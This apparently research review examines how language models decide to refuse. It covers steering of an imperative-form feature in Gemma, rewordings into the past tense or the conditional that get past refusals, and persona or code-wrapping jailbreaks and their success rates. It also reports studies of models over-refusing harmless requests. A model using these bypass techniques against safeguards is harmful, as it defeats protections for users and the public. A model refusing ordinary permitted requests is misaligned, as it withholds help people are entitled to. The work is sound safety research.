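Klerings and colleagues used existing autoencoders for Gemma-2 2B and a refusal direction that earlier researchers had found in its fifteenth layer. Let R be the strength of the activations along that direction. For harmful conditionals that Gemma had answered, they computed the gradient of R, which gives how much R would change if each earlier activation changed slightly. The product RG_i = d_i · ∇R, where d_i is the direction of feature i, estimates how much strengthening that feature would push Gemma towards refusing.

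They used answered requests because these are near the boundary between answering and refusing, where a small change is most informative. They took the highest-scoring features in layers 1 to 5 and kept those that were more active on commands than on conditionals in a separate collection of texts. They then read the labels and picked the features that seemed to concern grammar or phrasing. Feature 3347 in layer 5, labelled "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands", had the strongest effect.

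### What changing the feature did

The researchers strengthened or weakened this feature while Gemma read each request, without altering the text.

| Change | Requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 3347 strengthened | 97 harmful rewordings that Gemma had answered | 100% became refusals |
| Random features strengthened (mean of three) | The same 97 | 18% became refusals |
| Feature 3347 strengthened | Harmless rewordings that Gemma had answered | 49% to 66% became refusals, depending on the form |
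| Feature 3347 weakened | 100 harmful commands that Gemma had refused | 8% got harmful answers, 23% got any answer |
| Feature 3347 weakened | 25 harmless commands that Gemma had refused | 36% got answers |

Klerings and colleagues propose that Gemma refuses when a request both has the form of a command and seems harmful. Weakening the grammar feature rarely made Gemma answer harmful commands, so command form alone doesn't explain refusal. Strengthening the feature made more difference than it should have if only harm mattered. In a control experiment, three other models refused almost none of 60 everyday commands, which shows that command form is not enough without some sign of harm.

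They call this rule a "soft AND-gate". Under a strict AND-gate, Gemma would refuse only when both conditions were met, so it would have answered every harmful conditional, but it refused 76 of the 100. The results look more like a sum, in which apparent harm and command form each add to a score and Gemma refuses once the score passes a threshold. A plainly harmful request would usually pass the threshold in any form, a borderline one would pass it only as a command, and an everyday command would stay well below it.

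Gemma's ordinary behaviour fits this too. The command form made it refuse more of both the harmful and the harmless requests. It refused all the harmful commands and 25% of the harmless ones, compared with 76% of the harmful conditionals and 8% of the harmless ones.

The 8% from weakening one feature is also less surprising when compared with 24% rather than 100%, because the most successful rewording, which turned the harmful commands into conditionals, got harmful answers to only 24% of them. Weakening the feature had about a third of that effect. The text still contained the command, and other features could have carried the same signal.

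The harmless requests in this test share topics with the harmful ones, so the experiment can't show whether the "harm" part of the rule is a response to harm or to alarming subject matter. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025), which introduced the search method and applied it to the same layer of the same model, provides some evidence that meaning matters. It started from three innocent requests, including one about getting a client to pay for a service. The features that most favoured refusal concerned topics such as scams and infectious disease. Strengthening the scam feature made Gemma refuse to explain how to scam people, although nobody had asked how to. Three hand-written prompts are a small sample, but they show that features other than those for command form can also trigger refusals.

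### How far to trust the label

Feature 3347's effect on refusal is more certain than its link to command form. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that a label based on the text that activates a feature can be a poor guide to what steering it does. One feature in the same Gemma model was labelled as concerning chatbots' disclaimers about being an AI, but steering it far enough in the negative direction replaced the disclaimers with a voice that spoke as "we". Klerings and colleagues accept that the labels are rough, and they rely mainly on the effects of steering, but steering shows only that feature 3347 promotes refusal. The evidence that it represents command form is its label and its greater activity on commands.

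The other features they tested suggest a different interpretation. Strengthening a feature for phrases beginning with "how to" turned 96% of the answered harmful requests into refusals, and strengthening one for queries and requests for information did so for 78%. When they repeated the search in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the features they reported had labels about instructions or guidance, and strengthening them produced refusals in 97% and 98% of cases. These features may all represent someone wanting to be told how to do something. Wanting instructions is closer to the hazard than grammar is, because a person who wants them is more likely to use them than someone who is curious about history. The signal therefore isn't arbitrary, though a model that relies on it still makes a mistake when it gives the same instructions in reply to a conditional.

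The comparison with random features also slightly favours feature 3347, because the researchers chose it from thousands as one they expected to increase refusal. Features with equally high scores but no connection to phrasing would have made a tougher comparison. Even so, the difference between 100% and 18% is large, and similar results in two other models make a fluke unlikely.

Park and colleagues looked for the cause of the past-tense weakness in attention heads, the components that move information between words. They searched four open models for heads that were active when past-tense attacks worked but not when they failed. Switching these heads off lowered the attack's success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, from starting rates of 28% to 51%. Switching off random heads lowered it by only 1 or 2 points. The tense-related heads therefore contribute to the failure, but most of it remains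 without them.

### Commands in the training data

Klerings and colleagues suspected that models learn to associate refusal with commands because commands are so common in their training data. They examined three public collections of post-training data, the examples developers use after pretraining, and classified the last sentence of each English prompt as a command or a question. In the data for Olmo 3, commands made up 81% to 87% at every stage, compared with 59% to 81% for Apertus and 60% to 82% for Tulu 3.

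These figures show that models get little practice with other forms, but that doesn't explain why a command would make refusal more likely. A cue is a useful shortcut only if it helps predict the right response, and most commands in the data are ordinary requests that the model should answer. The safety examples for Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 were also more evenly divided between commands and questions than the rest of the data.

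Suppose a collection of commands and questions has 900 ordinary requests, 90% of them commands, and 100 requests that the model should refuse, 60% of them commands. The model should refuse about 7% of the commands and 31% of the questions. A model that learned from form alone would therefore refuse questions more often than commands, which is the opposite of what happened. The counts also leave out conditionals and nominalised requests, which Gemma answered most often. A better explanation may be that the models had too few examples of refusals in unfamiliar forms.

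Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, offer related evidence that models connect sentence patterns with kinds of task. To each of 1,000 harmful requests, they added a sentence whose pattern is common in a part of the training data that contains no refusals. OLMo-2-7B's refusal rate fell from 40% to 2.5%. When they kept the pattern but replaced the added sentence's words with synonyms, the rate fell only to 36%, which suggests that the pattern alone did not cause the larger drop. The added sentence also gave the model a second task, which could have distracted it from the harmful one. Some sentences taken from mathematics data raised the refusal rate.

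### Retraining with varied grammar

Klerings and colleagues tested their explanation directly by training three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on a tenth of Tulu 3's fine-tuning data. Each version started from the base model, which had received no safety training. The first version's data included no safety examples. For the other two, safety examples made up 1% of the data. These were all written as commands for the second version and in a mixture of grammatical forms for the third. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of ten attempts.

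| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Safety examples as commands | Safety examples in mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Statement | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Conditional | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Nominalised | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Present-tense question | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Past-tense question | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Future-tense question | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
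| Passive question | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.13 |

Safety examples written as commands taught the model to refuse every harmful command, but lowered the rate for conditionals only from 0.90 to 0.85. Safety examples in a mixture of forms lowered it to 0.08. The average across all eight forms was 0.41 with commands only and 0.12 with the mixture. Because the two models differed only in how the safety examples were phrased, this is good evidence that the grammar of those examples affects which requests a model refuses.

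Training on safety examples written only as commands doesn't explain the whole 85-point gap between conditionals and commands. The model with no safety examples gave harmful answers to 90% of conditionals and 38% of commands, a gap of 52 points. That gap might come from pretraining, the other fine-tuning data or changes to the requests themselves when they were reworded.

The mixture also made the model worse at refusing commands, with harmful answers rising from 0.00 to 0.23. Klerings and colleagues give two likely reasons: fewer of the safety examples were now commands, and the other 99% of the data still consisted mostly of commands the model was supposed to obey. The model seems to have learned something about each form separately, at least in part, because a model that judged harm regardless of grammar would have kept refusing commands.

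Every form in the test had also appeared in the mixed training data, and the same model had generated both sets of rewordings, so we don't know how the retrained model would respond to a form that wasn't in its training data. Scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions barely changed, but the researchers don't report over-refusal for the three models. This is a serious omission because over-refusal was the main drawback when Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained on past-tense refusals. The researchers present the retraining as a test of the cause, not as a complete remedy.

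### Larger models and another language

*Mood Matters* used only English requests and open models, and it examined internal features only in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested three much more capable models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in English and in Hausa, a major West African language. They wrote 60 requests about harms such as fraud, exam cheating and homemade firearms, put each into several time frames, and collected one answer per version. Across both languages, 60.0% of answers to present-tense requests were unsafe, compared with 84.4% for the past tense and 42.8% for the future. In each language, all three models gave unsafe answers more often to past-tense requests than to present-tense ones.

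The future tense seems to have made models more likely to give harmful answers in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment but less likely in Said and Sani's. Different baselines could explain this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared future-tense questions with direct requests that were mostly commands, whereas Said and Sani's present-tense example is already a question. In both studies, the past tense led to harmful answers more often than the future tense did.

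Said and Sani's wording changed the tense and also moved the activity several years into the past or future. A question about the future may get a vaguer and therefore safer answer because nobody knows what will happen. The high rate for the present tense suggests that many of the requests were about things the models discuss fairly freely, or that the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was strict. Gemini agreed with human experts on 87% of a sample of 270 answers, and most of its errors were harmful answers it missed.

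GPT-5.1 in English gives the clearest comparison because it was the only model that handled most of the present-tense requests safely. Its share of unsafe answers rose from 38% in the present tense to 83% in the past tense. More capable models still had the past-tense weakness in late 2025, although all three have since had successors. Said and Sani did not test the conditional.

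## Harmless requests that contain dangerous-sounding words

Rewording a harmful request can stop a model from refusing it, but this doesn't show what the model was responding to before, because the new wording might just have been unfamiliar. The reverse test is to ask for something harmless in alarming language. If models respond to labels, they should refuse these requests too, and those refusals can't be responses to harm because the requests are harmless.

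### XSTest in 2023

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's 250 harmless questions by hand, 25 for each of ten ways a harmless question can resemble a dangerous one. Some contain a word with two meanings, or a figure of speech such as "killing time". Others concern an act that is harmless because of its setting, such as stealing a car in a video game.

With its original system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of these questions and partly refused another 22%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about harmless settings. A small model from Mistral fully or partly refused only four of the 250 questions, but it also complied with most of XSTest's dangerous requests. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters.

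Röttger and colleagues blame "lexical overfitting", meaning that the models had learned to react to certain words instead of the meaning of the whole question. They couldn't check this against the training data, which Meta had not published. Some of Llama 2's answers show that it had understood the question. Asked about killing time at an airport, it declined to promote harmful activities and then suggested ways to pass the time. Removing the system prompt, a general instruction to be careful, cut full refusals from 38% to 14% without retraining, so how much the words mattered depended on that instruction.

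Added safeguards can still make models refuse harmless requests that contain dangerous-sounding words. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports that two jailbreak defences kept refusals below 1% on ordinary science, maths and coding tasks, but raised them on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points.

### Over-refusal in 2026

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent several public test sets to six commercial models in August 2026. A reply counted as a refusal if two LLM judges both classed it as one. In the table, the first three sets contain harmless requests and StrongREJECT contains harmful ones.

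| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, model's own refusals | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, with classifier blocks | 1.6% | 23.6% | 28.7% | 97.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
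| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

These models hardly ever refuse XSTest questions, which is real progress, but XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on it or on similar questions. The two newer sets are difficult by design. OR-Bench-Hard, for example, consists of requests that strong models still tend to refuse, so refusal rates on it are far higher than an ordinary user would see. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests in Anthropic's own tests, and that most of these refusals were on subjects such as chemical weapons and human trafficking.

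Models that refuse similar shares of harmful requests can differ widely in how often they refuse harmless ones. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini refused similar shares of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, but GPT-5 mini refused nearly four times as many of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. On HarmBench, however, GPT-5 mini refused 94% of harmful requests and Gemini 3 Flash refused 82%.

Claude Opus 5 has two rows because a separate classifier can block a request before the model finishes replying. On OR-Bench-Hard, this classifier accounts for about three-quarters of the total over-refusal rate. A product's over-refusal rate can therefore be a poor guide to what its model learned in safety training.

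Developers sometimes choose a crude filter on purpose. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it chose a classifier that responded to a question's topic and diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company accepted the false alarms because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It later rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained it, which cut biology diversions by about 85%.

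### Learning to refuse the harmless part of a request

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, investigated why models learn to refuse harmless requests. They suspected that the cause was the harmless parts of harmful training examples. For example, a request for help breaking into an office filing cabinet to steal documents has harmless parts, such as the office, the cabinet and getting hold of documents. Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model may learn to associate these parts with refusing too.

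The researchers call these surface cues refusal triggers. To isolate them, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request and rewrite the request to keep only those. The filing-cabinet request became a question about retrieving the documents legally and securely. If GPT-4o wouldn't answer the rewritten request, they tried again. GPT-4o then wrote three further versions, each less like the original. Level 1 kept every object and action but changed the phrasing, level 2 could drop one object or action, and level 3 could drop several. At level 3, the example became a question only about how to obtain documents safely in an office.

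Xue and colleagues then gave refusal training to a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals someone had previously removed. The training minimised

L = α · Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(harmless request, answer),

where ℓ is larger the less probable the model makes the desired response, and α sets the balance between learning to refuse and learning to answer. With α = 1, the harmless examples have no influence, and the model refused at least 96% of requests at every level. That shows little beyond the fact that a model trained only to refuse will refuse. The results for α = 0.2, where harmless examples do count, are more informative.

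| Harmless request | Refused before training | Refused after training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless remainder of a training example | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 45.4% |

The model refused requests more often the closer they were to a harmful training example. Llama 2 showed the same pattern under a different training method, refusing 67% of the remainders and 32% of the level 3 requests. Refusal rates were almost the same for the remainders and level 1. The experiment can't show whether the model responded to the subject or to particular words, because the published level 1 example keeps nearly all the important words and mainly rearranges them.

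Xue and colleagues also compared a retrained Llama 2's activations on everyday requests with its activations on the refusal triggers. Requests the model refused had activations closer to those of the triggers than requests it answered. They take this as evidence that resemblance to the triggers causes refusal. However, they measured activations at the last word of the request, where activations often already indicate whether a model is about to refuse. The model also refused about 95% of the triggers, so the refused requests and the triggers may have similar activations simply because the model was about to refuse both.

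### Training on the harmless remainders

If the harmless remainders cause over-refusal, teaching a model to answer them should reduce it. For the second half of the formula, Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, with 248 built from the triggers. These are the results for Llama 3.

| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With triggers |
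|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests (Koala), refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School maths (GSM8K), refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Harmless requests in JailbreakBench, refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| OR-Bench-Hard, refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, answered | 86% | 1% | 8% |

Training on the 248 examples led to far fewer refusals of harmless requests than training on the 22,000, with only a small loss of safety. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings these refusals below the level before training, but their figures for Llama 3 are above that level on every harmless test. Across the other models and training methods, refusals fell below the starting level in only two cases. The scoring is also crude because it searches replies for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a useless answer to a harmful request counts as a successful attack if it contains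 none of them.

The strangest result in the table is the 96% refusal rate for school maths. A maths problem has little in common with a request to steal documents, so the model can't have refused mainly because the problems resembled harmful examples. A more likely explanation is that Alpaca made the training too easy. A model can distinguish Alpaca's instructions from the harmful requests by style alone, and might learn to refuse anything that doesn't look like Alpaca. That shortcut stops working when the harmless examples closely match the harmful ones, because then the two differ mostly in harm.

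A further test supports this explanation. When Xue and colleagues built the harmless training examples from level 2 requests instead of the original triggers, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21% to 55%. With level 3 requests they reached 60%, about as bad as with Alpaca. So what a model learns to refuse depends heavily on which harmless examples it is trained on alongside the harmful ones, and the harmless examples that most resemble the harmful ones have the most effect.

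### The same question with a different background

Wu and colleagues designed CB-Bench to test for both kinds of error. It has 150 groups of four requests, one for each combination of alarming or calm wording and harmful or harmless outcome. GPT-4o wrote the requests and people filtered them. Each request gives a sentence or two of background and then asks a question. Each group has one harmful question and one related harmless question, usually about the law, and each question appears once after a sinister background and once after a respectable one. In one harmless request with a sinister background, someone who has been picking the neighbours' locks asks about the law on owning lockpicking tools.

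The benchmark gives two error rates. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful questions that the model answers with the respectable background, counting only those it refused with the sinister one. Over-refusal is the share of harmless questions that it refuses with the sinister background, counting only those it answered with the respectable one. The researchers combine these as

CB-Score = ½ (harmful compliance × harmfulness + over-refusal × helpfulness),

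where LLM judges grade how harmful the harmful answers are and how much helpfulness the refusals cost. They rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | CB-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 18% | 65% | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 84% | 9% | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 43% | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B, ordinary version | 20% | 38% | 0.23 |
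| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 18% | 57% | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 65% | 9% | 0.28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (reasoning) | 17% | 46% | 0.26 |

Llama 3 and the DeepSeek model have nearly the same CB-Score but make opposite mistakes, so the two rates are more useful than the score. The rates are also more reliable. Three human annotators agreed on whether a reply was a refusal in 84% of cases, but their harmfulness grades on a five-point scale were within one point of each other in only 61%.

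Wu and colleagues interpret the trade-off between the two errors as a sign that models attend to wording and neglect outcomes. The same trade-off would also appear if some models were simply more cautious than others. Consistent with this, *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.84 between how many harmful requests a model refuses and how many harmless ones it refuses. Anthropic reported a similar pattern when Claude Sonnet 5 replaced Sonnet 4.6 in its coding tool. The new model refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably, but it also refused more harmless requests.

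Pairing the requests doesn't fully remove this problem. A model that refused one request in ten at random, regardless of background or question, would answer 90% of the harmful questions the second time after refusing them the first time, and would over-refuse 10% of the harmless ones. Those figures are close to the DeepSeek model's 84% and 9%. To measure the effect of the background, we need to compare how often a model refuses the same questions with each background, across all the questions and not just those it refused or answered the first time. For harmful questions, this effect is r(1,1) − r(0,1), which the published rates don't give.

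For Llama 3, though, the background almost certainly did matter. A model that refused 65% of all requests at random would also refuse most plainly worded harmless questions, but *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that Llama 3 refused only 4.2% of the harmless questions in XSTest. It seems to cope well with a single alarming word but badly with a sinister background.

That background usually states what the user intends or has already done, so it adds more than alarming wording. An announced plan to commit a crime is a fair reason to refuse a harmful question, but refusing a harmless question about penalties is much harder to justify. So CB-Bench's over-refusal rate is better evidence of misplaced caution than its harmful compliance rate is evidence that models respond to labels rather than hazards.

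The table also contradicts part of what Wu and colleagues conclude about reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They report that these models do worse than ordinary ones, mainly because they over-refuse. But four of the six they tested over-refused less than 10% of the time, less often than any ordinary model in the study, and failed by answering between 65% and 84% of the harmful questions. The claim does fit Qwen3, whose reasoning version over-refused 57% of the time, compared with 38% for the ordinary version. The DeepSeek model, however, over-refused far less than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which comes from the same base model, and complied with far more harmful requests. DeepSeek trained that smaller base model on the output of its R1 model, so the result may have had much less safety training than Meta's Instruct version, and the difference may have nothing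 to do with reasoning.

### Explanations instead of instructions

Jordan also changed what people asked for, not just how they asked, in a study of the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, expects a refusal and then asks for something smaller. In the main experiment, Jordan asked models to name, for example, the advertising agency most complacent about its problems. Claude Opus 5 answered 29% of such questions when they came first and 66% when they followed a more extreme version. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 25% to 2%. The questions were identical in both cases, so neither their wording nor their consequences can explain the changes. But Opus 5 mostly declined because it would have been guessing, so these results are weak evidence about safety training.

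The more relevant experiment used refusals from public test sets. Jordan selected requests for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send, that a model refused on some tries and answered on others. For 265 of them, an acceptable rewrite asked for an explanation of the same topic instead. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four new tries. Because the originals were borderline, Jordan estimates that about 29 would have been answered four times by chance, even without being rewritten.

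The rewriting kept the topic but changed what the model had to produce. It also inevitably changed the words and sometimes the grammar, either of which can affect refusals on its own. Jordan acknowledges that the study lacks the obvious control, rewrites that use new words but still ask for something usable. Without that control, we can't say how many of the 263 refusals would have disappeared anyway, especially since the models already answered these requests some of the time.

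A smaller comparison by Jordan suggests that stated motives matter less than CB-Bench implies, at least when nobody sounds malicious. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 75% of requests that would benefit other people and 77% of matching requests that would benefit only the user, a difference well within the margin of error.

If the result for explanations holds up, it is evidence against the simplest form of the label theory, because both versions of a request would use the topic's usual vocabulary. The result also fits the steering experiments on Gemma, in which features associated with wanting instructions made refusals more likely.

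In refusing requests for instructions but answering requests for explanations, the models seem to have responded to whether an answer would be usable at all, not to whether it would help someone do harm. All 265 requests came from sets classed as harmless or controversial, and none came from the harmful sets. Where the original request was harmless, a good judge of harm would have answered it as readily as the rewrite. Testing whether models respond to harm would mean varying how much practical help a harmful request seeks, keeping its wording as similar as possible, and grading the answers for the help they give. Jordan's judges checked only whether the models complied. A request for an explanation can still get a dangerous answer, as the past-tense questions did.

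## Whether models recognise harm they do not refuse

A model that answers a reworded harmful request may have missed the hazard, or recognised it and answered anyway. Refusal rates don't distinguish between these cases, so researchers have looked for separate signs of recognition and refusal in models' activations.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions, from AdvBench, HarmBench and two similar sets, and on 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

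r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless).

They repeated this at every layer and at each of the special tokens that chat software adds to mark the end of the user's message. (A token is a word, part of a word or a marker.) Each combination of layer and token gave a candidate direction, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing little else.

Adding the vector r to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests. With r added, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

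The experiment shows that this direction causes refusals, but not what it represents. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones, and alarming wording was much more common in the harmful group, so the subtraction can't separate harm, refusal and alarming wording from one another. Arditi and colleagues accept that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger", and the yoga answer fits that reading.

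Treating refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of tasks a model can't do, and found that the directions differed, but steering along any of them had much the same effect on behaviour.

### Two signals at two tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harm from refusal by including plainly worded requests that a model had handled wrongly, both harmful ones it had answered and harmless ones it had refused. They checked whether the model's activations on each one were closer to its activations on harmful requests it had refused or on harmless requests it had answered.

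At the last token of the user's instruction, the model's internal representations of harmful requests resembled those of other harmful requests, even when the model went on to answer them. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the closing markers, the representations of harmful requests it answered resembled those of harmless requests it answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The model has processed the entire request by both points, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that it represents harm at the first, and that whether it will refuse or answer has been determined by the time it reaches the second.

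Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first token, again by subtracting averages. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between this direction and the refusal direction was only about 0.1, on a scale from 1 for identical directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to −1 for opposite ones.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone don't show that the two do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a given request, such as one for help making a cake, could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Recognising harm would lead to "Certainly", and refusing would lead to "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

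The change to "Certainly" is good evidence, because a signal that only produced refusals would not make a model say that. The unchanged "No" is much weaker evidence, because "No" is itself a word of refusal and the refusal direction seems to push the model towards it whatever the request. Adding that direction produced "No" even when the request was for a bomb, where the model would otherwise have said "Certainly". The unchanged answer therefore can't show that the model's judgement stayed the same. When a reader asked what counted as refusal here, Zhao and colleagues said they had counted "No" replies, and described the direction's effect as "more shallow" than a decision to decline.

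### When a rewritten request succeeds

Zhao and colleagues then examined successful jailbreaks. The refusal signal was weak for every kind of jailbreak, but the harm signal stayed strong for some. Among the persuasively worded requests that got past Qwen2, the harm signal in the model's own activations identified 75% as harmful, while the guard model Llama Guard 3 identified 17.8%. Training a model to accept harmful requests also left its harm signal largely intact.

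In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B under three kinds of jailbreak, and found that the outcome depends on how the jailbreak rewrites the request. The table shows the pattern in Llama for successful jailbreaks.

| What the jailbreak does | Harm signal after reading | Refusal signal after reading | Harm signal while answering |
|---|---|---|---|
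| Adds a persona around the request | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewords the request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Hides the request in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Only the persona prompts are a clear case of a model recognising harm and answering anyway. When a request was reworded, the model no longer registered it as harmful, and it answered even though its refusal signal was present. So the refusal direction, at least as Chua and colleagues measured it, doesn't always determine whether the model refuses.

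The harm signal measured after the model reads a request also behaves much as a signal for alarming words would. A persona prompt usually leaves the original request in place, while rewording replaces its words and code obscures them. Chua and colleagues computed their harm direction from 300 AdvBench requests and 300 ordinary ones, and the two sets differ in wording as well as harm. Zhao and colleagues' detector may have caught the persuasive requests it did because they kept more of the original words.

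Chua and colleagues conclude from the last column that models recognise harmful content while writing it, but too late to change course. But a harmful answer states explicitly what a calmly worded request left out, so a detector of alarming words would also respond to it. For each jailbreak, the researchers also measured the signal at the point in the answer where it peaked, which makes recognition look stronger than it was on average.

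### How the signals separate across layers

In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tracked signals for harm recognition and refusal through every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They measured the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests, both in ordinary runs and in runs with the attention heads most responsible for refusal switched off. Their recognition direction roughly follows the difference that remains with those heads off. Their refusal direction follows the ordinary difference minus that remainder, which is the part that depends on the refusal heads.

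The similarity between the harm and refusal directions was about −0.9 in early layers and close to that of random pairs in late ones. *Knowing without Acting* describes the early link as a reflex that disappears in later layers, so the model can represent harm there without refusing.

The early figure may come partly from the method, because D_off appears in the two formulas with opposite signs, which can make the directions look opposed. For example, if switching off the heads doubled the difference between harmful and harmless requests, D_on would be half of D_off. The refusal direction would then be −½ D_off, exactly opposite to the recognition direction, even if the model had no refusal signal. The late separation is better supported, because Chua and colleagues also found that the two directions were furthest apart in Llama's late layers, without using this subtraction.

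The steering results are more informative than the angles. Wu, Xie and colleagues wrote 100 prompts with both an innocent and a sinister interpretation, half story openings and half requests for instructions. They added the recognition direction and counted how often the model took the sinister interpretation.

| Model | Sinister interpretation, unsteered | Sinister interpretation, steered | Refusals among the steered ones |
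|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 42% | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% | 74% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 96% | 93.8% |

The paper's title describes only Llama, which usually wrote something dark with a warning attached. In Mistral and Qwen, steering the model to recognise harm nearly always made it refuse, so recognition and refusal were still closely connected. Llama's responses may also have been appropriate. Steering made its stories grim, for example by adding a smell of burning trash to a peaceful scene by the water, but a model doesn't need to refuse to write a grim story. The steering direction may represent general unpleasantness as much as harm.

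In a further experiment in *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues strengthened the recognition direction up to twentyfold with the refusal heads already off, and this never produced a refusal. The result mainly confirms that refusal needs those heads. It doesn't show that an intact model would ignore such a strong signal.

### The same requests in six languages

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, looked for the two signals, harm and refusal, in Sarvam-30B, an open Indian model that reasons in writing before it answers. Like other multilingual models, it sometimes refuses a harmful request in one language but answers it in another. They used 100 harmful requests, each with a harmless twin, in English and in Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam translations. They computed a harm direction for each language from the end of the request, and a refusal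 direction from the point in the output where the model refused or complied.

The harm directions for different languages were very similar in layer 11, a little past the middle of the network's 19 layers. English matched the Indian languages with a similarity of about 0.90, and the Indian languages matched one another at 0.95. A probe could identify the language of a request 99.6% of the time in layer 1 but only 40% of the time in layer 11, compared with 17% for guessing. The model seems to represent harm in much the same way regardless of language.

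This rules out a signal tied to particular English words. The signal could still be for alarming ideas, a surface cue that a good translation preserves.

The change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly at right angles to the harm direction in every layer, with a cosine similarity between -0.10 and 0.10. It was concentrated late in the network, growing in size from 2.2 in layer 4 to 81.7 in layer 18. Steering suggests that one still causes the other, which is possible even when two directions are at right angles.

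Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction in layer 10 to harmful requests that the model had answered. Adding it in a single pass made refusal words more likely for a few layers, but the effect had disappeared by the output. Adding it at every step as the model wrote turned 65% of the harmful answers into refusals, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same strength. It turned only 4% of answers to harmless requests into refusals. Steering worked well in early and middle layers but much less well after layer 12. In this model, the harm signal appears to shape a decision that develops as the model writes.

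They conclude that the gap between languages "is not a failure to detect harm", but their measurements suggest that weaker detection in the other languages plays some part. The harm direction was longer in English (37.4, compared with 22 to 25 in the other languages), which means that harmful and harmless requests were further apart, and probes detected harm about 7 percentage points more accurately in English. If strengthening the harm signal restores refusals, the signal in the requests that the model answered may have been strong enough for a probe to detect but too weak to make the model refuse.

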